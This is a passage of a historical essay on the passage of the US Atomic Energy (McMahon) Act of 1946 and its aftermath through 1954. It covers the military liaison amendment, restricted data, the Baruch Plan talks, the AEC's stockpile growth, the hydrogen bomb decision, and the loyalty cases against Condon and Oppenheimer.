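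Truman sided with McMahon. In a letter dated 1 February (Truman Library, 1946), he called the subject one of "paramount importance and urgency" and put a civilian commission first among his recommendations. With the President's support and the May–Johnson bill stuck in Congress, McMahon seemed to be winning.

News of a spy ring broke within days. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected the previous September with documents about Soviet spying in Canada, but the governments concerned had kept his defection secret. In mid-February the Canadian authorities detained about a dozen suspects. In March the British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had worked at the atomic laboratory in Montreal and had given the Soviets samples of uranium.

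Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nine* names Groves as a possible source for a Washington columnist who reported that the Russians were after atomic secrets. Groves had a motive, since he was telling Congress at the time that the McMahon bill was weak on security, but the evidence doesn't prove that he was a source.

The Nunn May case was a poor argument for military control, because he had passed on his information during the wartime partnership, when Groves ran the American side and secrecy was tightest. It was a much more effective argument for secrecy, because senators could no longer treat Soviet spying as hypothetical. The scientists felt the suspicion themselves. Higinbotham, who by then ran the Federation's Washington office, met FBI agents every week at a coffee shop on 14th Street. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb, he briefed them on the Federation's civic partner,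 the National Committee on Atomic Information, which the Bureau suspected of communist ties.

### The Vandenberg amendment

According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves then persuaded Arthur Vandenberg, who had held up the May–Johnson bill in the autumn, to propose a "military liaison board" for the commission. The Senate committee adopted the amendment on 12 March by six votes to one, with McMahon opposed.

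Under the first version of the proposal, the President would appoint the board, which could take up anything it considered relevant to the common defence and security. If the board disliked the commission's actions, it could appeal to the President. The scientists thought this would give the Army back most of what it had lost. Almost anything in atomic energy, from a uranium mine to a university reactor, could plausibly affect the country's security, so the board could have inspected and challenged nearly all the commission's work.

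The Federation and its allies urged people to write to the committee, which received thousands of letters. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce and former vice-president, warned that the amendment could lead to military fascism. He exaggerated, since the board could not give the commission orders, but his warning helped make the amendment's wording national news.

Vandenberg revised his text, and the committee accepted the new version on 2 April. The final wording, in the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), creates a Military Liaison Committee, whose members the Secretaries of War and the Navy choose. Its powers work as follows:

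- The commission must consult it on matters relating to "military applications", including the making, use and storage of bombs, fissionable material for military research, and the secrecy of weapons information.
- The commission and the liaison committee must each keep the other fully informed about these matters.
- If the liaison committee objects to something the commission does or fails to do, it can complain to the two Secretaries. Either of them can take the complaint to the President, whose decision is final.

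The change from "common defence and security" to "military applications" kept the officers out of most civilian research and industry. The restriction was weaker than it might have been, because the liaison committee itself decided which matters related to military applications. The new appeal procedure probably mattered as much, because officers could no longer go to the President unless a civilian Secretary agreed with them.

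The public protest deserves a good part of the credit for the rewritten amendment, since Vandenberg had little other reason to change a text his committee had approved by six to one. But he kept the idea of a liaison body, and the compromise probably made the bill easier for conservative senators to accept. The Senate passed it on 1 June by voice vote, without recorded opposition.

### The House and the conference committee

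In the House the bill went to May's Military Affairs Committee, which had approved its rival the previous November and was unlikely to favor this one. The House passed the bill on 20 July by 265 votes to 79, but with amendments that would have changed it a good deal. Time reported that the House version put one representative of the armed forces on the commission itself.

A conference committee of senators and representatives then had to agree on a single text. Vandenberg, whose amendment had alarmed the scientists in March, led the senators who insisted on an all-civilian commission, and in July the House gave way. He was therefore largely responsible for keeping officers off the commission. He seems to have believed throughout that the armed forces should be heard but should not vote.

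The conference also argued about patents. The Senate's version barred private patents on methods of making bombs or fissionable material, and some representatives objected. Senator Millikin, who had asked about lead, defended the Senate's version in a 90-minute speech. Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition* suggests in its title that he was protecting his own investments. Miller, one of the bill's drafters, gave a more favourable account two years later, writing that Millikin had studied the House's objections and decided that only the Senate's section would preserve secrecy and serve the public in a field "developed entirely at taxpayers' expense". That view was fairly ordinary in 1946, and an investor can hold it sincerely.

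The conference removed most of the important House amendments but kept harsher penalties for giving away secrets. Both houses approved the final text on 26 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

### The three texts compared

The table sets the May–Johnson bill, as National WWII Museum and Drueding describe it, beside McMahon's first version and the Act.

| Subject | May–Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | McMahon Act, August 1946 |
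|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Part-time, with a full-time administrator and deputy | Five, full-time | Five, full-time; the President can remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance |
| Military role | Officers could serve as administrator and deputy | No military body attached to the commission | Military Liaison Committee; an officer directs the Division of Military Application |
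| Weapons custody | Commission holds materials and plants, but officers could run it | Commission | Commission, until the President orders it to deliver weapons to the armed forces |
| Secrecy | Commission can stop the release of any information at its source | Basic research is free, and technical information is released liberally | "Restricted data" stays secret unless the commission releases it |
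| Penalties | Up to 10 years for breaking a security rule, 30 for passing information to harm the country | Existing Espionage Act | Up to death for disclosure meant to injure the country, 20 years if meant to help a foreign one, 10 if the person had reason to expect either |
| Patents | Commission takes custody of patents in the field | Compulsory licences, to prevent private monopolies | None for making bombs or fissionable material; other essential inventions open to licensed users for a royalty |
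| Private research | Commission has full power over fission and transmutation research on any scale | Free, with government support | No licence needed, but the government owns the fissionable material and can inspect the work |

Congress relied on an older law to keep active-duty officers off the Atomic Energy Commission, and did not write into the Act that commissioners must be civilians. Under the older law, an Army officer on active service who took a civil office lost his Army commission. The Act sets aside that law and others like it for one post, the director of the Division of Military Application, which implies that they applied to every other post. A general could still have joined the Atomic Energy Commission, but only after leaving active service.

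Under the McMahon Act, civilian control of the weapons meant control by the President, with the commission as his custodian. The commission could build bombs only with the President's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. It owned the bombs it built and took over those the Army already had. The President could order it to hand any of them to the armed forces, or could authorise the armed forces to make their own. He could have given the Army the entire stockpile the day after signing the Act. President and the Bomb points out that these provisions all concern custody, meaning who physically holds a weapon, and that the Act contains nothing about who may decide to use one.

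Congress also kept some power for itself. The Act created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, and required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". Unlike the investigating committee that Vandenberg had proposed in 1945, it was permanent, and every bill on atomic energy had to go through it.

### Restricted data

The largest change between McMahon's first bill and the Act was in the rules on information. The first bill aimed to promote the free dissemination of basic science. The Act replaced this aim with a programme for "the control of scientific and technical information", which would allow enough information to be released to encourage progress.

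The Act carries out this control through a new legal category called restricted data. It covers "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and generating power from it. The only exception is data the commission decides it can publish without harming the country's security.

This reversed the usual way of keeping a government secret. Normally, information is free until an official decides that a document would be dangerous in the wrong hands and stamps it secret. Restricted data is secret from the start and stays secret until the commission decides otherwise. The definition also doesn't mention where the data came from. A university physicist who thought of a better way to separate uranium, working only from published papers, could have created restricted data by writing the idea down. Lawyers later called such information "born secret".

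Vannevar Bush had proposed nearly the opposite in the summer of 1945. According to notes of an Interim Committee meeting, he thought the censorship provisions in the War Department's draft were too broad. He suggested that the law permit any publication that did not endanger national security, and that the commission write rules to carry this out. Bush later defended the May–Johnson bill in public, and most of the scientists considered him an opponent, but his advice on publication was more liberal than the law Congress eventually passed.

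A bill meant to free science ended up restricting it partly because of timing. The committee was revising the section on information just as the spy case became public, and few senators wanted to vote for "maximum liberality" that month. But the original section also had a weakness, which the graphite measurement illustrates. If nobody could reliably tell which results were basic, a cautious legislator would want the doubtful ones withheld until an expert had reviewed them. The restricted data category applied that rule to the whole field.

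Its drafters could reasonably have thought it an improvement on May–Johnson. It limits secrecy to three subjects, whereas the May–Johnson commission could have stopped the release of anything. Under the Act, the commission should also encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms" on which science depends, and it may not add secrecy conditions to its research contracts beyond what the law already requires. But the three subjects, read literally, cover a large part of nuclear physics and engineering, including the civilian power stations that many people hoped for.

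The Act's penalties were mixed too. The scientists had been outraged that the May–Johnson bill threatened them with ten years in prison, yet the Act they had campaigned for allowed the death penalty. But a jury could recommend death or life imprisonment only for people who meant to injure the United States. The penalties for disclosing restricted data applied only to people who intended to harm the country or help a foreign one, or had reason to believe the information would be used that way. An honest mistake in a lecture was not a crime under that section, and only the Attorney General could order a prosecution. A scientist who broke a security rule by accident may well have been safer under the Act than under May–Johnson. He might not have felt safer, since a prosecutor would be the first to judge what he had reason to believe.

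The rules on access affected more people. Before anyone working under contract could see restricted data, the FBI had to investigate their "character, associations, and loyalty", and the commission had to decide that they posed no danger. The commission's own employees also had to be investigated, except in emergencies, though Manhattan Project staff could keep working while they waited. The McMahon Act thus made a political background check a normal condition of peacetime employment across a whole branch of science, something the scientists had not asked for.

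The Act also barred the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with all other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards against atomic weapons existed. The ban applied to Britain, even though Roosevelt had promised Churchill at Hyde Park that their countries would cooperate after the war. Most of the members of Congress who voted on the Act had never heard of that agreement.

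That clause exposes a difficulty in the scientists' position. They had argued that openness and international control belonged together and were both urgent. Congress accepted the connection but concluded that the country should keep its information secret until international control existed, and then share it. The United States had presented its plan for such control only in June, and if negotiations failed, the temporary secrecy would have no end date.

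### Did the scientists win civilian control?

The usual story is that the scientists defeated a military bill and won a civilian law. The rival view is that both bills were largely civilian and the real dispute was over secrecy and research.

The May–Johnson bill was arguably less military than the scientists' slogan of "military control" implied. The President would also have appointed its commissioners, with Senate confirmation. According to the National WWII Museum, the administrator and his deputy were meant to be civilians, and officers could take those posts only in certain circumstances, such as a security threat declared by the President. Much of the scientists' criticism in the autumn of 1945 was about other parts of the bill. Time reported that they disliked its emphasis on secrecy, which they thought reflected the Army's habit of treating the atom as a weapon and ignoring it as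 a frontier of knowledge. "Military control" was also easier to campaign against than the discretion of part-time commissioners.

But the difference over the armed forces was real. Full-time commissioners could run the organisation themselves, and the law kept serving officers out of all but one of its senior posts. Custody of the bombs also mattered in practice, which is why Groves fought over it. Under Truman the commission kept almost the entire stockpile, because officials feared that the military might use the weapons too soon. If nobody had really been arguing about military power, it would also be hard to explain why the first version of the Vandenberg amendment caused such an uproar and why its supporters had to withdraw it.

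The scientists did win something on civilian control, though less than the slogan implied. They won more clearly on research. The act dropped the clause that would have put every small experiment with transmutation under the commission's authority, let universities build small reactors, and ordered the commission to distribute enough fissionable material for "widespread independent research". They mostly lost on secrecy, and their celebrated victory looks a good deal smaller if the fight was about secrecy.

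They also got a clause, which few accounts of the Act mention, providing that if the United States joined an international agreement on atomic energy, any conflicting part of the Act would lose its force. The May–Johnson bill had contained no such clause, which alarmed the scientists. Congress gave up little, since the Senate or both houses would have to approve any such agreement, but the clause meant that no one could use the new law as an excuse for rejecting one.

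The Act dismayed some of the people who had lobbied for the bill. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist, had just been in Washington for the Association of Cambridge Scientists, where he and a colleague from MIT tried to persuade congressmen that civilian control should be complete. He told The Harvard Crimson, in *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*, that the Act was "terrible but not as bad as it might have been". He thought it gave only the appearance of civilian control, and he objected to the liaison committee, the strict security rules and the President's power to let the armed forces make atomic weapons.

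The Act required the officers on the liaison committee to keep the commission fully informed of all the atomic energy work of the War and Navy Departments. Furry was therefore wrong to complain that they could keep their own files closed while the commission had to tell them everything. Still, the officers might not comply, and the law set no specific penalty for those who did not. Furry also remarked that a great deal would depend on whom the President appointed. The scientists had said much the same about the May–Johnson bill, and had given it as a reason to vote that bill down.

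## What followed the victory, 1946–1954

By August 1946 the atomic scientists had their civilian commission, but most of them cared more about international control. Drueding describes it as the goal they most wanted and least knew how to pursue. Their campaign for it failed, and the commission they had helped create spent most of its money on bombs.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The United States, Britain and Canada publicly committed themselves to international control of atomic energy in November 1945. A month later the Soviet Union joined the United States and Britain in proposing a United Nations commission on the subject. Byrnes, by then Secretary of State, needed a plan to take to the commission, so in January 1946 he appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his Under Secretary, that included Bush, Conant and Groves. The committee gave the technical work to five consultants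 led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. Oppenheimer was the only physicist among the five. In March the State Department published the result, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

The consultants began with inspection, as Bush and Conant had in 1944. Countries would promise not to build bombs, and international inspectors would check. After seven weeks of nearly full-time work, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail. They had several reasons:

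- Making material for power stations and making it for bombs are the same process most of the way, so a country could do nearly all the work of building a bomb without breaking its promise.
- One uranium separation plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters and keep track of scientists and probably students.
- Inspectors would have to know at least as much as the people trying to deceive them, but few good scientists would want the job. It offered a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".
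- Every inspection would question a country's good faith, and countries that suspected one another would have more reason to cheat.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments and giving it to an international Atomic Development Authority, which would control the world's uranium, run the plants that made bomb material and do all the research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use small research reactors and radioactive tracers. Inspectors would have a much easier job, because anyone else who ran a separation plant would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose.

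The idea depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. The consultants wrote that control would be vastly harder if a bomb could be made from clay or iron. They also thought that nobody would sustain the fusion of light nuclei, which powers the sun, on earth in the foreseeable future. The United States exploded a fusion device six years later, but it needed a fission bomb for ignition, so controlling uranium would still have worked.

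The plan could not stop a government from seizing the Authority's plants on its territory. The consultants promised only that other countries would have warning. They thought such a government would need about a year to build enough bombs to be a serious threat, which would give other countries time to go to war with conventional weapons.

The United States would give up its lead in stages, starting with scientific information and ending with the construction of the bomb. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable country one year out of five. It stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the start or on any particular date. This reassured Congress, but it was the part the Soviet Union was least likely to accept.

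### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised several presidents, to present the American plan. The administration apparently hoped that senators who feared giving away secrets would trust him, according to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress (Wu, 1972). Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and he brought in bankers and a mining engineer as advisers. One of them, John Hancock, complained that scientists brought the inflexibility of their work into politics. Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to stay on under Baruch, partly because they wanted to be free to criticise him.

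Baruch kept the international authority but added punishments, and insisted that no country be able to veto them. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block action against itself. Baruch argued that a country might have a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so there would be no time for a long debate.

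Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues unanimously opposed abolishing the veto, because punishing a great power would mean war, and that war would be no easier to fight without a veto. The United States had itself wanted the veto a year earlier, because it would not let other countries order American troops into battle. Baruch had wanted to negotiate the abolition of all weapons, but Byrnes refused. Wu suggests that Baruch may have tried to make atomic control as strict as possible to compensate.

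Baruch told the UN commission's first meeting, on 14 June 1946, that its members had come to choose "between the quick and the dead". He promised that once a system of control and punishment was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had (Baruch, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then work out how to check compliance. He also refused to give up the veto. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs without knowing whether anyone else was building them. On 1 July, while the delegates were still discussing the two proposals, the US Navy conducted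 an atomic test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

Gosling calls the United Nations debate over Bernard Baruch's plan for international control of atomic energy a debate in name only. On 31 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Talks continued until November 1949. At one point the delegates couldn't agree on what "destruction" of a bomb meant, because the Americans wanted to keep the nuclear material for peaceful use.

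### Could any plan have succeeded?

The main argument that no plan could have worked is that Stalin was determined to build a bomb. The historian David Holloway points out in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build one. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

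Cables from Stalin's files show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov that the Soviet position looked weak because the Soviets seemed to oppose any verification. Within a month Stalin had approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Holloway thinks Stalin mainly wanted to deny the Americans a political advantage, so it made sense to criticise Baruch while offering a reasonable alternative, though the proposal could also be read as movement towards a deal.

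The opposing argument is that American diplomats never tested how far the Soviets would go. Wu relies on Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official who wrote a history of the negotiations. In 1947 the Soviet delegation suggested that the control agency could take decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". By asking which cases, the Americans might have moved the discussion from the Security Council veto to the much less sensitive question of how inspectors would work. Baruch had resigned by then, but his successors kept to his position. Bechhoefer thought Baruch's demand had let the Soviets reject the plan "for the wrong reason", without having to say what they thought of international ownership.

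Holloway's case is stronger on abolishing the bomb. Even without the punishments, Stalin would have had to let foreigners run factories inside the Soviet Union and trust the United States to disarm later. Bechhoefer may be right that a more flexible American delegation could have learned more about Soviet intentions, and perhaps reached some smaller agreement on inspection. But it's hard to see how that would have stopped the Soviet bomb programme, which was already under way.

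The failure also prolonged the McMahon Act's ban on sharing industrial atomic information with other countries. Congress had presented the ban as temporary but kept it until rewriting the Act in 1954.

### Einstein's Emergency Committee

The scientists tried to build public support for international control. In 1946 they published *One World or None*, a collection of essays for general readers on what atomic war would be like. Drueding calls the book their greatest educational effort. That year Einstein became chairman of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which was set up to raise money for the movement. Its other members included Szilard, Urey and Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos. In May Einstein sent a telegram to prominent Americans asking for $200,000 to fund a national campaign to persuade people that "a new type of thinking is essential".

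These appeals made the scientists well known but had little effect on the negotiations. In the autumn of 1945 they had needed to persuade Congress, whose members read letters from voters and could vote a bill down. For international control they also had to persuade Stalin, and American public opinion could not help them do that. The American government already officially supported international control. When the talks stalled, Americans could easily conclude that the Soviet Union was to blame and that the United States needed more bombs.

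In the summer of 1946, the National Committee on Atomic Information, the Federation's civic partner, dismissed its director, Daniel Melcher. The committee denied that the dismissal was political, but Drueding concludes from FBI documents that its leaders were trying to remove any possible communist influence.

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* outlasted the other parts of the campaign. In June 1947 it put a clock on its cover, set at seven minutes to midnight, to show how close its editors thought the world was to catastrophe. After the Soviet test in 1949, they moved the hand to three minutes to midnight.

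### A civilian agency that made bombs

Truman made Lilienthal the first chairman of the AEC, which should have reassured scientists like Furry who worried about who would be appointed. Of the other four commissioners, only Robert Bacher, a Los Alamos physicist, was a scientist. Lewis Strauss, a banker and reserve admiral, was the most conservative.

Lilienthal hoped to develop peaceful uses of atomic energy, but the AEC soon had to put most of its resources into weapons. Buck (1983) writes in *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* that military work took most of the agency's time and budget for two decades. In the official account, *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Hewlett and Duncan (1972) treat this shift as the main theme of the AEC's first six years.

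In April 1947 the members of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) told Truman how few bombs the country had, and that none were assembled. They thought the number too secret to put in their written report. They then authorised two more plutonium reactors at Hanford and another uranium separation plant at Oak Ridge. In the spring of 1948 they tested new designs to replace the wartime bombs, which workers had practically made by hand. After the Korean War began in June 1950, the AEC spent $3 billion in three years on new plants, more than the whole Manhattan Project had cost.

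The government later declassified the yearly totals.

| Year | US nuclear weapons | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Army runs the project |
| 1946 | 9 | Truman signs the McMahon Act |
| 1947 | 13 | AEC takes over |
| 1948 | 50 | Tests of new designs in the Pacific |
| 1949 | 170 | First Soviet test |
| 1950 | 299 | Hydrogen bomb decision; Korean War begins |
| 1951 | 438 | Air Force receives nuclear cores |
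| 1952 | 841 | First full-scale test of a hydrogen device |
| 1953 | 1,169 | Soviet Union tests a bomb with fusion fuel |
| 1954 | 1,703 | Oppenheimer loses his clearance |

The US nuclear stockpile grew thirteenfold between 1947 and 1949, mostly before the first Soviet test, and tenfold over the next five years. The first increase came before the Korean War, while Lilienthal chaired the civilian AEC, so neither war nor Army control can explain it. The AEC ran the factories, but the armed forces said how many bombs they needed and the President approved production each year. Its civilian commissioners had no obvious reason to refuse, particularly during a crisis in Europe.

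These numbers were secret, so hardly anyone outside the government could object to them. In May 1949 the Federation of American Scientists (1949) protested that only a few top officials knew how many bombs there were, although the figure mattered for judging defence and foreign policy. It backed McMahon's proposal for a public discussion of whether to release the figure. Truman said the stockpile was not a matter for public discussion.

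### From civilian to military custody

The armed forces started asking for custody of the bombs in 1947. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal put the request to Truman, who turned it down. According to Lilienthal's diary, Truman said the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Civilian custody probably mattered most at this point, since Truman was under real pressure and the law gave him an easy way to say no.

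Civilian control of nuclear weapons weakened after the Korean War began. In April 1951 Truman transferred nine nuclear cores, the parts containing the plutonium or uranium, to the Air Force. In September 1952 he approved a rule that gave the armed forces custody of weapons kept overseas and of as many in the United States as they needed to be ready for war. Eisenhower transferred many more, and by the end of the 1950s the armed forces held most of the stockpile.

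The McMahon Act already allowed all of this, so the scientists' success on custody lasted only as long as presidents agreed with them. Military planners also had a practical reason for the change, because keeping a bomb's core in one agency's vault and its bomber at another's airfield looked increasingly dangerous as the stockpile grew and warning times shortened.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

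The McMahon Act had also created a General Advisory Committee of nine scientists and engineers to advise the AEC. Oppenheimer chaired it, and its members included Conant, Fermi and Rabi. After the Soviet test, Strauss urged the AEC to make a "quantum jump" by developing a hydrogen bomb. Such a weapon would use a fission bomb to heat forms of hydrogen until they fused, and its power had no theoretical limit. Teller had been working on the idea since the war.

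The Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee met from 28 to 30 October 1949. All eight members present advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was abroad and had written that he disliked the prospect but could not conclude that the country should hold back.

Their report combined technical, military and moral arguments. Nobody had a hydrogen bomb design known to work, although the committee thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. The bomb might need large amounts of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen made in the same reactors as plutonium, and producing that tritium would mean making fewer atomic bombs. The committee also thought atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with, even if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb first. It wanted the country to make more atomic bombs,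 including smaller ones for the battlefield.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, argued that the United States should never build the hydrogen bomb. They wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide", because it could destroy so large an area that any use would kill vast numbers of civilians. They hoped that American restraint would set an example. Fermi and Rabi called the bomb "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. Both thought the United States would probably detect another country's test even without inspectors.

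In June 1945 Oppenheimer and Fermi endorsed using the atomic bomb while disclaiming any special competence in politics. Four years later both gave political and moral advice without that disclaimer. They now had more standing because they belonged to a permanent committee created by law, and they were advising before the hydrogen bomb existed.

The AEC divided three to two against a crash programme, with Strauss and Gordon Dean in favour. Teller, Lawrence and the Berkeley physicist Luis Alvarez also lobbied for the bomb. So did one of its strongest supporters, McMahon, who had been the scientists' main ally in 1946 and now chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted it too. Truman asked Acheson, Lilienthal and the new Defense Secretary, Louis Johnson, to advise him, and on 31 January 1950 they met him for about seven minutes. He asked whether the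 Russians could build such a bomb. When his advisers said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice, and that day he announced his decision to go ahead.

The public and most scientists had almost no part in this argument, which took place largely in secret. A few days after the announcement, twelve physicists, including Bethe, asked the government to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first. The law that had given scientists an official voice on the committee also let the AEC censor them. When Bethe wrote an article about the bomb for *Scientific American*, the AEC demanded cuts and had about 3,000 printed copies burned, although Bethe said the information in the article was already public.

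The advisers turned out to be right about the design. Bethe testified in 1954 that there had been no clear technical programme when Truman made his decision, and that new calculations soon made the original design look less and less promising. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different design that worked. The United States tested it in November 1952, sooner than the committee's five-year estimate.

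It is much less certain whether restraint would have influenced the Soviet Union. Soviet physicists had started work on a hydrogen bomb before Truman's decision, and Stalin would probably have seen an American promise as a trick or a sign of weakness. But the advice didn't depend entirely on Soviet goodwill. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that the United States already had so many atomic bombs that it could have waited for evidence of a Soviet test and still caught up in time. If York was right, Truman passed up a low-risk chance, though probably a small one, to avoid a much more destructive kind of arms race.

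### Loyalty investigations and the Condon case

Scientists who had campaigned in 1945 and 1946 became easy targets once politicians started looking for communists. The McMahon Act already required investigations of people who needed restricted data, and in 1947 Truman added loyalty checks for all federal employees. Some scientists lost jobs or clearances because of their friends and political activities.

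Condon had helped McMahon's committee write the Act and now directed the National Bureau of Standards. On 1 March 1948 the House Committee on Un-American Activities, which investigated alleged subversives, called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". Jessica Wang's *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty* (2001) traces the attack to the fight over the McMahon bill. J. Parnell Thomas, the committee's chairman, had been one of the most bitter opponents of civilian control. The committee had begun investigating politically active scientists at Oak Ridge in June 1946, while the House was considering the bill.

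Thomas's committee complained that Condon knew foreigners and leftists, that he belonged to a society for exchanging published research with Soviet scientists, and that his AEC clearance was "pending", but it did not accuse him of anything illegal. The clearance was pending because the AEC had a backlog. The committee also quoted an FBI letter about Condon's contact with an alleged spy, but left out the next sentence, in which the FBI wrote that there was no evidence that their contacts were related to espionage.

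The FAS, the American Physical Society and the National Academy of Sciences all supported Condon. Some 150 scientists, including nine Nobel Prize winners, endorsed a dinner that the Emergency Committee held in his honour. The AEC cleared him that summer. In September Truman greeted him on stage at a scientific meeting and denounced smears against scientists as un-American.

The investigations started again in 1951, after what had looked like a complete victory. Condon left the government that August for a job in industry, partly because he was tired of defending himself. In 1954 the Navy cleared him for a classified project, then withdrew the clearance in October after a newspaper reported it. Vice-President Richard Nixon, who was campaigning in the congressional elections, took credit for the withdrawal. Condon had by then passed four reviews, and he gave up rather than face a fifth. New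 York University withdrew an offer to make him head of its physics department amid rumours that it would lose federal money.

Condon's experience shows why winning one case wasn't enough for scientists. Accusers lost little by repeating old charges, and Condon had to answer them every time. Other scientists could see that even the director of a federal bureau, with the President's support, could not stop the accusations.

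### Oppenheimer's clearance

In November 1953 William Borden, who had run the Joint Committee's staff under McMahon, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was more probably than not a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information. Strauss, by then chairman of the AEC, told Oppenheimer he could resign as a consultant or face a hearing, and he chose the hearing.

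Most of the charges against Oppenheimer concerned his left-wing friends and relatives before the war, and his lies to security officers in 1943 about an approach from a friend on behalf of the Soviets. The government had known about these for years and had cleared him anyway. It also charged that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and continued to do so after Truman decided to develop it. Conant testified for him and pointed out that he himself had opposed the bomb at least as strongly. Teller testified that he did not doubt Oppenheimer's loyalty, but would feel safer if public matters were in other hands.

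The three-man hearing board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance, even though it found that he was loyal and had kept secrets well. The AEC agreed by four to one on 29 June 1954, a day before his consultant's contract would have expired. The commissioners in the majority said they relied on his character and associations, not his opinions about the hydrogen bomb. Henry Smyth, the author of the Smyth Report and by then the only scientist on the commission, dissented.

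The McMahon Act of 1946 made "character, associations, and loyalty" the test for security clearance. Groves, who had cleared Oppenheimer in 1943, testified that he would not clear him under the Act as he understood it. The scientists had campaigned for the Act, which contained a stricter test than the Army had used in wartime, and a civilian commission applied that test to Oppenheimer, the best-known scientist among them.

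The hydrogen bomb charge should never have been on the list, even if the commissioners were sincere in setting it aside and even though Oppenheimer's lies in 1943 were a serious matter. It gave every future adviser reason to fear that somebody might treat unwelcome advice as evidence of disloyalty. In December 2022 the Secretary of Energy cancelled the 1954 decision because the AEC had not followed its own rules.

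### The decline of the FAS

The movement was already weak when Oppenheimer lost his clearance. In the spring of 1949 some members of Congress found that the AEC had given fellowships to two alleged communists. The fellowships were for research that wasn't secret, and Lilienthal argued that the AEC should award them on academic merit alone. He got so little support from scientists that he had to back down and require applicants to take a loyalty oath and state that they were not communists. The Federation admitted in its newsletter that this was largely the scientists' fault.

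The Federation reacted faster when Senator Bourke Hickenlooper demanded Lilienthal's resignation for "incredible mismanagement", partly over a loss of uranium that its specialists considered trivial. In about ten days the Washington office sent some fifty telegrams, and at least seven local groups met to organise letters to Congress. One newspaper compared the response to the fight over the McMahon bill. But the office was relying on volunteers and asking members for money, and Higinbotham had to return to Washington to help. The Federation could still mobilise people in an emergency, but it was now trying to protect what it had won in 1946 and no longer had much hope of winning anything new.

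Drueding writes that financial and political troubles had essentially shut down the wider movement by 1950, although the FAS survived. The failure at the UN had taken away the movement's main purpose, and accusations of disloyalty made membership risky. Leaders also began asking members to separate their political opinions carefully from scientific facts, as Arthur Compton had urged in 1945.

Szilard eventually drew a different conclusion. In the early 1960s he founded the Council for a Livable World to raise campaign money for Senate candidates who wanted to end the arms race. In a memorandum to potential supporters, he wrote that distinguished scientists would be heard in Washington but might not be listened to unless they could deliver votes or contributions.

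### What civilian control achieved

Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, concludes that civilian control was the only main political aim with which the scientists had some success. Civilian control probably made it harder for military officers to treat atomic bombs as ordinary weapons in the late 1940s, while the rules for using them were still unsettled. It did not limit the number of bombs or protect scientists who disagreed with the government.

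The most important of those rules, that only the President can order a nuclear attack, did not come from the McMahon Act. Truman had ordered on 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, that nobody should drop another atomic bomb without his express authority, and a secret policy paper of September 1948 left the decision to the President. In November 1950 Truman seemed to tell reporters that the commander in Korea would decide whether to use the bomb, but the White House quickly corrected him.

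Civilian custody supported the rule because, for several years, officers had no complete bombs to use without permission. Szilard's petition had asked Truman to make the decision himself, and the rule required later presidents to do so. But it gave no one else a say, so neither the AEC nor Congress could stop a president who wanted to use the bomb.

The scientists got more of what they wanted for research. The AEC turned the Met Lab's successor at Argonne, near Chicago, into a large research centre and supported a new laboratory that nine universities ran at Brookhaven, on Long Island. It also sold or gave researchers radioactive materials that had been scarce before the war, and biologists used them to trace chemical processes in living cells.

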